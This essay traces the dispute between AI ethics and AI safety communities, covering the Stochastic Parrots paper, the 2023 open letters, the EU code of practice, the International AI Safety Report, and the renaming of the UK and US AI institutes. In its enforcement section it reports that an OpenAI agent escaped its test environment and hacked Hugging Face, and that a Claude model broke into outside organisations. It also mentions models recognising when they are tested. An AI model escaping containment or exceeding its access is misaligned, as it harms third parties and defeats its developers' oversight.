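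The Gemini episode raises a different difficulty. If Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the definition that most reduces harm, then a word's political effects matter too. If Albergotti was right that work against bioweapons loses support when it shares a label with disputes about diversity, the broad definition could prevent less harm than the narrow one, even if it describes the field better. They don't discuss this possibility, and nobody has much evidence about whether it is true.

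Their practical proposals are easier to accept than the argument from the three communities. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences and in the same journals, and they want funders to support safety work that never mentions catastrophe. They also want AI companies to merge their separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. None of this requires anyone to weigh copyright infringement against a pandemic. A researcher who studies how chatbots spread false information can learn from one who studies whether models deceive their developers, whichever problem is more important.

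## The open letters of 2023 and the replies to them

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two organisations concerned about advanced AI published open letters. The March letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the May letter was a single sentence about the risk of human extinction from AI. AI ethics researchers criticised both. Some of their anger dated from 2020, when Google parted with Timnit Gebru over a paper about language models.

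### The paper and the dismissal

As companies built ever larger language models, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) how big is too big. They wanted researchers to weigh the drawbacks before building another.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with energy use. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. It also considers who is harmed by these emissions and who benefits from the models. The Maldives will probably be under water by 2100, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language of the islands.

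"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raised concerns about the text that models learn from. The internet, despite its size, doesn't represent everyone. OpenAI trained GPT-2, for example, on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. Attempts to clean the data can make this worse. One method removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, including pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. Datasets had also become too large to document afterwards, so nobody could say what a model had learned from.

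The title comes from Bender and colleagues' argument that a language model is trained only on the form of language, not on what it refers to. It therefore strings words together according to probability, like a parrot with a random element ("stochastic" means random). People still read the result as if somebody meant it, though nobody is accountable for what it says. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Extremists could also use generated text to fill a recruitment forum with invented supporters.

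Given what language models can do now, the claim that they understand nothing is much harder to defend than it was in 2021. Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" doesn't depend on that claim, since a model that understood every word would still use electricity and could still have learned its opinions from Reddit. But the claim matters to the later debate, because anyone who thinks language models only parrot text will find it absurd to fear them as minds.

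Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, another of the four authors, co-led Google's ethical AI team. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because it used such models for almost every search in English, as Fast Company's *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* points out. In late 2020 the company told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She said she would resign after a transition period if Google would not address her concerns. According to Fortune (2020), Google replied that it rejected her conditions and accepted her resignation immediately, and objected to an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her.

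Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) reports that more than 4,500 people, including researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind, signed a letter demanding an explanation. Fortune (2021) reported in February that Google had fired Mitchell too. The paper came out at the FAccT conference a month later, with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" as its fourth author.

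Many people in AI ethics concluded that companies would not tolerate research that threatened their products. According to VentureBeat, Gebru told a workshop soon afterwards that she still supported people who did research at corporations. But in an op-ed reposted by CompTIA, an industry association, she said that when people asked her how to regulate AI, she always began with labour protections and antitrust law.

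The dismissals also affected how ethics researchers responded to people who began warning of extinction. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, the co-founder of AI Now, had left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a Pentagon contract. She says Google forced her out, and Google says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said that Hinton "didn't really show up" when Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks, and that by "existential" he meant a threat to men like himself. Hinton's silence in 2020 helps to explain why Whittaker treated him as a latecomer when she might have welcomed a famous ally against Google, though it has no bearing on whether he was right about AI.

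### Six months

The letter of March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then two weeks old, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public, verifiable and joined by every important developer, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit them. Other AI research could continue.

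The signers gave two main reasons. The first was that companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. The second was that OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need to get independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast they increased computing power, and the signers said that point had come.

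The letter mixes different kinds of harm. The signers asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. The first question could have come from AI ethics and the last two from LessWrong. The signers also proposed a mix of policies, including watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm and the tracking of large computing clusters. The first footnote cites work from both groups in alphabetical order, so *Stochastic Parrots* comes directly before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

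The central demand was vague. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) didn't clarify this. It applies the pause to models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test, since people may prefer a smaller model's answers, as they did with InstructGPT.

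The number of signatures is also uncertain. The institute counts 31,810, but a student paper from that spring gives more than 50,000. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the institute then began to verify new names. Elon Musk, the most famous real signer, gave critics another reason to be suspicious. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* notes that his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. He had also left OpenAI on bad terms.

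### The reply from the people in the first footnote

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) answered the letter on 31 March. It objected first to the letter's language, arguing that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and encourage people to trust a chatbot as though someone were behind it. It argued that such phrases also shift blame from the people who built the systems to the systems themselves.

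They then objected to the letter's motive, longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm for the sake of hypothetical risks. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed three: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread and reproduce oppression, and power is becoming concentrated in a few hands.

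Gebru and colleagues' other objections were about who gets to make decisions about AI. The signers of the pause letter wanted society to have time to "adapt". Gebru and colleagues answered that people should build machines that work for them, and that the race to larger models was a series of decisions made for profit, so people could choose more than its speed. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not decide, but didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to decide either. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as immigrants who face automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output.

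| Issue | The pause letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Systems that nobody can control, along with propaganda and lost jobs | Companies that exploit people and gather power |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same, and people should always know when they are looking at it |
| Liability | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for what their products put out |
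| Training data | No demand | Companies must document and disclose it |
| Labour | Help with economic disruption | Rules against exploitative working conditions |
| Larger models | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | No position for or against a pause |

The complaint that the letter addressed none of the present harms is partly unfair. Its signers wanted watermarks, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge, and objected to leaving decisions to technology executives. But the complaint is correct about exploited workers and data, which the letter does not mention.

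The last row of the table is odd because in 2021 Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had asked whether ever larger models were necessary at all, a more radical question than whether to wait six months. They might have had their own reasons to welcome a pause, but in their reply they neither welcomed one nor argued that it would do harm. Most of the reply is about the grounds for the demand and the people who made it.

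The dispute stems from a disagreement about control. The institute feared a machine that nobody could control, while Gebru and colleagues held that a company always controls the machine and that talk of uncontrollable minds helps the company avoid responsibility. Both could be true of the same system, since a court can hold a company liable for a model it was unable to stop. But liability is a weak remedy if the damage is as large as the institute feared, because the company and its victims might not survive.

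Many signers were closer to the critics than the letter suggests. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Hardly anyone had expected a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and the environment, and most did not foresee an apocalypse. They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice.

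The study was a student project for a course at MIT, and the signatories who answered may well have differed from those who didn't. Still, they were among the experts whose names gave the letter its authority, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people feared losing control of civilisation.

No leading company announced a pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and had probably slowed them, though he admitted that this was impossible to know.

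### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that the letter understated the danger and that its signers were "asking for too little to solve it". He respected them and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. But the letter was about "human-competitive" intelligence, and he feared what would happen once AI became smarter than people. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built such a system under present conditions.

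Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a six-month pause was too short. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the sense of "not killing literally everyone", could easily take half as long. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he argued that nobody would survive this one to learn from it.

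So he wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He said countries should shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. They should also be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later he added that he had meant conventional air strikes, even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

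Gebru and colleagues thought the pause letter worried too much about imaginary minds, while Yudkowsky thought it understated the danger of AI. Neither saw much value in its main proposal, a six-month pause. The pause would not give artists control over pictures already in a training set, and if Yudkowsky was right, alignment would still be about thirty years from a solution when it ended.

### Twenty-two words

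Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco, published a much shorter text. The *Statement on AI Risk* says only that reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction should be "a global priority", like work against pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, kept the statement to 22 words so that people could sign even if they disagreed about what might go wrong or what to do about it. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), he said that a menu of thirty proposals would have diluted the message. He also wanted to bring private worries into the open, and called the statement a "coming-out". He said many people in the field believed there were only a handful of "doomers" because the others kept quiet.

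The statement's brevity helped it collect signatures. More than 350 people had signed by the first day, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The pause letter had attracted few people from those companies. The environmental campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, as did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later helped to map the gap between safety and ethics papers. Another signer, the roboticist Scott Niekum, told NPR that he worried about everything from near-term effects on minorities to longer-term catastrophe (Michigan Public, 2023).

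In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers call it crucial to address the damage that AI already does, and Hendrycks mentions misinformation and malicious use, but the sentence people signed includes none of this.

Neither LeCun nor any other leader at Meta had signed by the day of release. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected many of the signers but didn't see how AI could cause extinction. Bengio faced disagreement even at Mila, his own institute in Montreal, where his colleagues Lajoie and Sridhar objected in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* to the focus on a rogue superintelligence.

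Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, gave the fullest reasons for rejecting the statement. They accepted that a future AI might wipe out humanity and that progress in 2023 might have made this more likely, but they denied that preventing it was a global priority, because a priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that a reckless or malicious person could do such damage with an AI's help long before an AI could do it alone. They also distrusted the company heads who had signed, because the rules these people proposed for future rogue AI would strengthen their own position.

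Lazar and colleagues argued that signers who believed current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments, while those who believed the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee should put more urgent harms first. They thought most signers were in the second group.

The first half of the dilemma is hard for someone who runs an AI company to answer, but Yudkowsky could answer it easily because he had already demanded a shutdown. The second half is weaker, because a problem's urgency depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If alignment needs thirty years of work, a danger twenty years away is urgent now. Lazar and colleagues could reply that nobody can usefully prepare for a technology that depends on an unknown discovery, and that institutions built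 to deal with present harms are the best preparation available. They make roughly that argument at the end of their essay. People were still disputing in 2026 the separate question of whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms.

### What a signature meant

The May statement committed its signers to very little. Its single sentence gives no probability or date for extinction and does not explain how it would happen. Signers did not promise to stop or slow their own work, and they did not endorse any law.

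The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI all seemed to him to belong in the same category, and he thought asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", said that he agreed with Lazar and colleagues about urgent harms, and resolved to stop signing group statements.

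Schneier signed by mistake, and there may not have been many like him. But Hendrycks wanted to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and the vague wording that attracted signatures also made them a poor measure of that.

The signers who did fear extinction disagreed about what to do. Bengio had also signed the pause letter, which asked companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Altman, another signer, ran the company that made GPT-4. He wanted government licences for the largest models, cooperation among the leading developers, and an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Schneier, who signed too, distrusted such plans. He argued in a later essay, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, that the regulation Altman favoured would be expensive to comply with and would protect the leading companies from start-ups.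 He preferred a publicly run AI project that would compete with the leading companies.

Some of the main signers have since moved further apart. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months after signing the March letter calling for a pause, and by 2024 he was campaigning against the guardrails on chatbots. Two of xAI's other founders signed the May statement.

The Future of Life Institute has moved towards both sets of critics. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in calling for American laws against present harms as well as future ones. In 2025, instead of a pause of fixed length, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. By the institute's count, 134,015 people have signed, including Hinton and Bengio, about four times as many as signed the pause letter. The proposed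 ban is narrower than Yudkowsky's because it covers superintelligence and not every large training run, but like his it has no end date.

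## Copyright, bias and loss of control in official lists of AI risks

Governments have less room than the signatories of an open letter to disagree about which harms they mean, because they have to tell companies which risks to assess and their own scientists what to test. Between 2023 and 2026 they drew up a European code of practice for AI companies, commissioned an international scientific report, and set and then changed the remits of the British and American AI safety institutes. All of these covered bias at some stage, but each later covered it less or not at all. Loss of control fared better, except in the United States.

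### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI products, such as software that sorts job applications, and general-purpose models, which companies like OpenAI train and other companies build into products. The rules for these models are brief, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft a more detailed voluntary code, which it published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it obeys the Act by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must show that it obeys the Act in some other way.

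The code has separate chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security. The first two apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* opens with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting of the third chapter. They assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised it.

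MLCommons had used a single grade to cover both nerve gas and copyright infringement. The European drafters assigned copyright and weapons to different working groups, so nobody had to weigh one against the other.

The copyright chapter helps companies meet a duty under the Act to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Signers promise that when they collect training data from the web, they will not bypass paywalls, will avoid known piracy sites, and will obey machine-readable notices in which owners reserve their rights. They also promise to take steps against infringing output and to handle complaints. The chapter does not require them to ask owners for consent or to pay them. EU law already lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out, and a voluntary code could not change that. The chapter does very little for an illustrator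 who learns about opt-outs only after a company has collected her pictures.

In July 2025 a coalition of European organisations of authors, performers, publishers and other rights-holders rejected the claim that the code struck a fair balance, and called the code a betrayal of the Act's objectives. WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video evidence, had already objected to the drafters' changes on copyright in March, in *EU AI Act* (2025). The creators' objections are partly to the opt-out rule itself, which the drafters inherited.

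Under the safety and security chapter, a company has to identify the systemic risks that its model poses, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete all this before it puts the model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that every provider in this group must always assess:

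- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Providers also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes this as a structured process in which a company lists risks and examines the nature and source of each. Through this process, a company may add discrimination to its assessment, but only if it concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, whereas it must assess loss of control regardless.

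### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination was more prominent in the earlier drafts. The second draft, from December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every provider of the most advanced models would have to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, listed it only in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without the subject's consent.

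Civil society groups protested at once in a joint letter to the Commission, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signers came from several parts of the movement and included the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with AI's effects on society; the European Writers' Council; and The Future Society, which works mainly on rules for the most advanced models. They argued that a list with loss of control but without fundamental rights would mislead companies about their duties under the Act, but they did not ask the drafters to remove loss of control.

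The drafters made the change partly to make compliance as easy as possible, so they built on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Ease of compliance mattered because several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The civil society groups replied that companies had written those frameworks for themselves, and that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. They pointed to MLCommons' list of hazards as proof that companies could identify such risks in practice. That example supports their point about child abuse, which MLCommons tests for, but not about bias, which is not on the list.

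The second reason was that other laws deal better with discrimination and privacy, since these harms depend on how somebody uses a model. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) finds gaps in each of those laws. Suppose a small company builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model, and the model ranks women lower. The AI Act requires the small company to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own tool. Only the developer can retrain the model, but its duties under that part of the Act usually don't extend to a tool that somebody else sells. The EU's Digital Services Act, which the drafters also cited, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

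The critics' best argument is that a bias originating in the model will reappear in every product built on it, and the company that could correct it once for everybody has no clear duty to look for it.

The drafters' third reason was legal. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Small, old models discriminate too, so the drafters concluded that discrimination did not qualify. Their critics pointed out that the definition later includes harm to fundamental rights, and that an introductory passage of the Act names harmful bias as an example of systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the law supported the critics.

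The word "specific" supports the drafters' position. But the Center for Democracy & Technology also had an answer that accepted their premise. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that result holds in general, at least one kind of discrimination increases with capability.

The change also affected outside checks on the companies. The third draft required companies to set a level of risk at which they would withhold a model, but only for risks on the compulsory list. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the company had identified, so a company that overlooked discrimination could pass an independent assessment without anyone testing for it. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, made the opposite complaint about the list in *EU AI Act* (2025). It described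 two of the compulsory categories as among the "most problematic" and worried about what the draft would mean for smaller developers.

In the final version, the drafters restored part of what they had removed. Companies must search for risks to fundamental rights, a stronger requirement than "potential consideration", but the drafters did not put discrimination back on the list of risks that companies must always assess.

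### xAI's partial signature

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the EU's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's own list, which it revises as signatures are confirmed, names 21 companies that signed the whole code, plus Elon Musk's xAI, which signed one chapter. Meta refused to sign. The major Chinese developers had not signed either as of January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

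| Company | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies that signed could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

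xAI announced that it supported AI safety and would therefore sign that chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would badly damage innovation. For xAI, then, "safety" covers weapons and loss of control but not the interests of the people whose work trains its models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had warned that a narrow definition would make this kind of selective concern easier, and xAI's choice looks like an example.

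But xAI chose a demanding chapter. By European Commission officials' count, the third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security and only two on transparency and copyright. A company that wanted to look responsible with the least effort would probably have signed the other two chapters and argued about this one. On the other hand, xAI published its own risk framework that August, so it would have done some of the safety work anyway, and documenting its training data better could have helped people sue it.

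The partial signature did not exempt xAI from the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

### The first enforcement

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. By then it had an unusual case to deal with, because in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. A Claude model that Anthropic was testing also broke into three outside organisations.

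Both companies gave the Commission's AI Office documents about the incidents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests concerned security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. Copyright and discrimination were not among the topics.

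As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it had only sent the companies questions and was still assessing their answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Commission may have no case. The Act exempts research, and both escapes happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the law applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. The code partly supports this view, because its signers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's development, before and after release. It is unclear whether a voluntary code can help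 extend the reach of a law. If it can't, Europe's compulsory category for loss of control doesn't cover the laboratory, where a new model would have its first chance to escape.

### What the International AI Safety Report stopped covering

Critics of the third draft cited the International AI Safety Report, which summarises what scientists know about advanced AI. Governments commissioned the report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Two months later, the Center for Democracy & Technology cited it to argue that the European draft was out of step with the rest of the world, because the report had counted privacy and environmental damage among the systemic risks. The joint letter from civil society quoted the report's statement that biased output was among the harms "already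 well established".

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), could not be used in the same way because its list of subjects is shorter. More than 100 experts again contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. Both editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Systemic" here means roughly that a harm comes from the spread of AI through society, which is different from its meaning in the AI Act.

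| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | A systemic risk with its own section. Training and output both challenge creators' consent, pay and control. | No section of its own |
| Bias | A malfunction with its own section. The harm is well established, and new evidence reveals subtler forms. | No section of its own |
| Privacy and the environment | Systemic risks, each with its own section | No sections of their own |
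| Labour | A systemic risk. AI could change many jobs, and economists disagree about how many people would lose work. | Still a systemic risk. No effect yet on total employment, but less demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. |
| Loss of control | A malfunction. Current systems are not capable of it, and experts disagree widely about its likelihood. | Still a malfunction. Current systems are not capable of it but are improving, and models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. |
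| Human autonomy | No section of its own | A systemic risk. Reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking, and companion apps have tens of millions of users. |

The 2026 entries on labour, loss of control and autonomy are based on AI Governance Tracker's summary of the risks described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The list is shorter because the second edition redefines its subject as "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, which Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm, describes as a narrower focus. A year earlier, the European drafters used nearly the same test when they asked whether a risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities. Copyright clearly fails that test, because a company can train any model, weak or strong, on stolen novels.

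The test works less well for bias. In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues described biased output as well established but also reported new and subtler forms of it, so it was an old harm that was still developing. The same could be said of fraud and faked images, which were just as well established, yet the second edition still covers them under malicious use, among the effects of AI-generated content. It also kept labour, although job losses worry many people besides specialists in frontier models. The narrower scope therefore mostly removed harms to people whom a model misjudges, or whose work and data go into it, rather than simply replacing present harms with future ones.

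This is also a loss for safety researchers. The 2025 edition pointed out that legal uncertainty over training data had led AI companies to share less information about it, which made independent safety research harder. An illustrator needs records of the training data to find out whether a company used her pictures, and a scientist needs the same records to find out whether a model was trained on descriptions of test procedures.

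Carina Prunkl, one of the second edition's leading writers, had argued in 2020 against dividing AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones, so indifference to the problems in between is an unlikely explanation for the change. The section on human autonomy covers the kind of slow, diffuse effect that she and Whittlestone thought this division hid.

According to the 2026 edition, agents could not yet act on their own for long enough to make loss-of-control scenarios real, though the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* quotes its warning that this period was "lengthening rapidly". The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic came within months. They fell well short of the report's scenario, in which people have no clear way to regain control, but they make it harder to treat the risk as hypothetical.

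### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and described it as the first state-backed organisation for the safety of advanced AI. The institute tests new models and does research, but it is not a regulator. UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it four areas for early tests:

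- abilities that would help criminals or people who want to build weapons
- effects on society, including biased output, discrimination and loss of privacy
- weaknesses in a model's safeguards
- loss of control.

Alondra Nelson was right that the institute concentrated on the most advanced systems, but the list of harms in its plan was about as broad as hers. Her complaint that the British had tried to narrow the meaning of "safety" is therefore only partly right about this plan.

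On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI.

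Kyle's explanations do not fit together well. He said that the institute's work would not change. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". Yet the founding document had included a promise to test for bias and discrimination. Kyle may have been right about the staff's daily work, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that it had focused on security from the start. If so, the government had dropped a promise that the institute had never made much effort to keep.

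Kyle also wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science and technology committee that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a competition for projects that make AI fairer and its work on assurance (checking that AI systems are trustworthy). Neither replaces testing the most advanced models before release, which was the institute's special ability.

Loss of control was missing from the announcement's list, but in the same letter Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said that Britain must not ignore this. The list still included two present harms, child sexual abuse and fraud. The government had separated crime and national security from fairness, rather than present harms from future ones.

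The present-harms camp objected strongly. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with the harms the government was leaving out. He mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought more could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that if the government lost interest in the data used to train AI models, the most powerful internet platforms would choose that data by themselves.

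People closer to the catastrophic-risk camp had fewer reasons to complain. Hogarth, who in 2023 had publicly called for a slower race towards "God-like AI", welcomed the new team as the next stage of the institute's work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to keep working with the institute. Neither was neutral, since Hogarth chaired the institute and Anthropic had just signed an agreement with the government on AI in public services.

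### The American institute loses more than its name

The Trump administration was openly hostile to the American AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up with a broad remit. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The institute's staff were not invited. Axios (2025) reported that about a week later the administration was planning to dismiss many of them, since most had not worked there long enough to have full job protection.

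The meaning of "bias" then changed when the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sent new instructions to the scientists who worked with it. The instructions removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, NIST also dropped work on tools to label synthetic content and trace its origin. Both the signers of the pause letter and the critics cited in its first footnote had asked for such tools in 2023.

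On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the centre to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with foreign ones, and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome.

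Lutnick's statement does not mention loss of control, and "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for a danger that people want to prevent before anyone can demonstrate it. He asked the centre to look for hidden malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries, whereas the catastrophic-risk camp worries that any sufficiently advanced model, including an American one, might hide its intentions.

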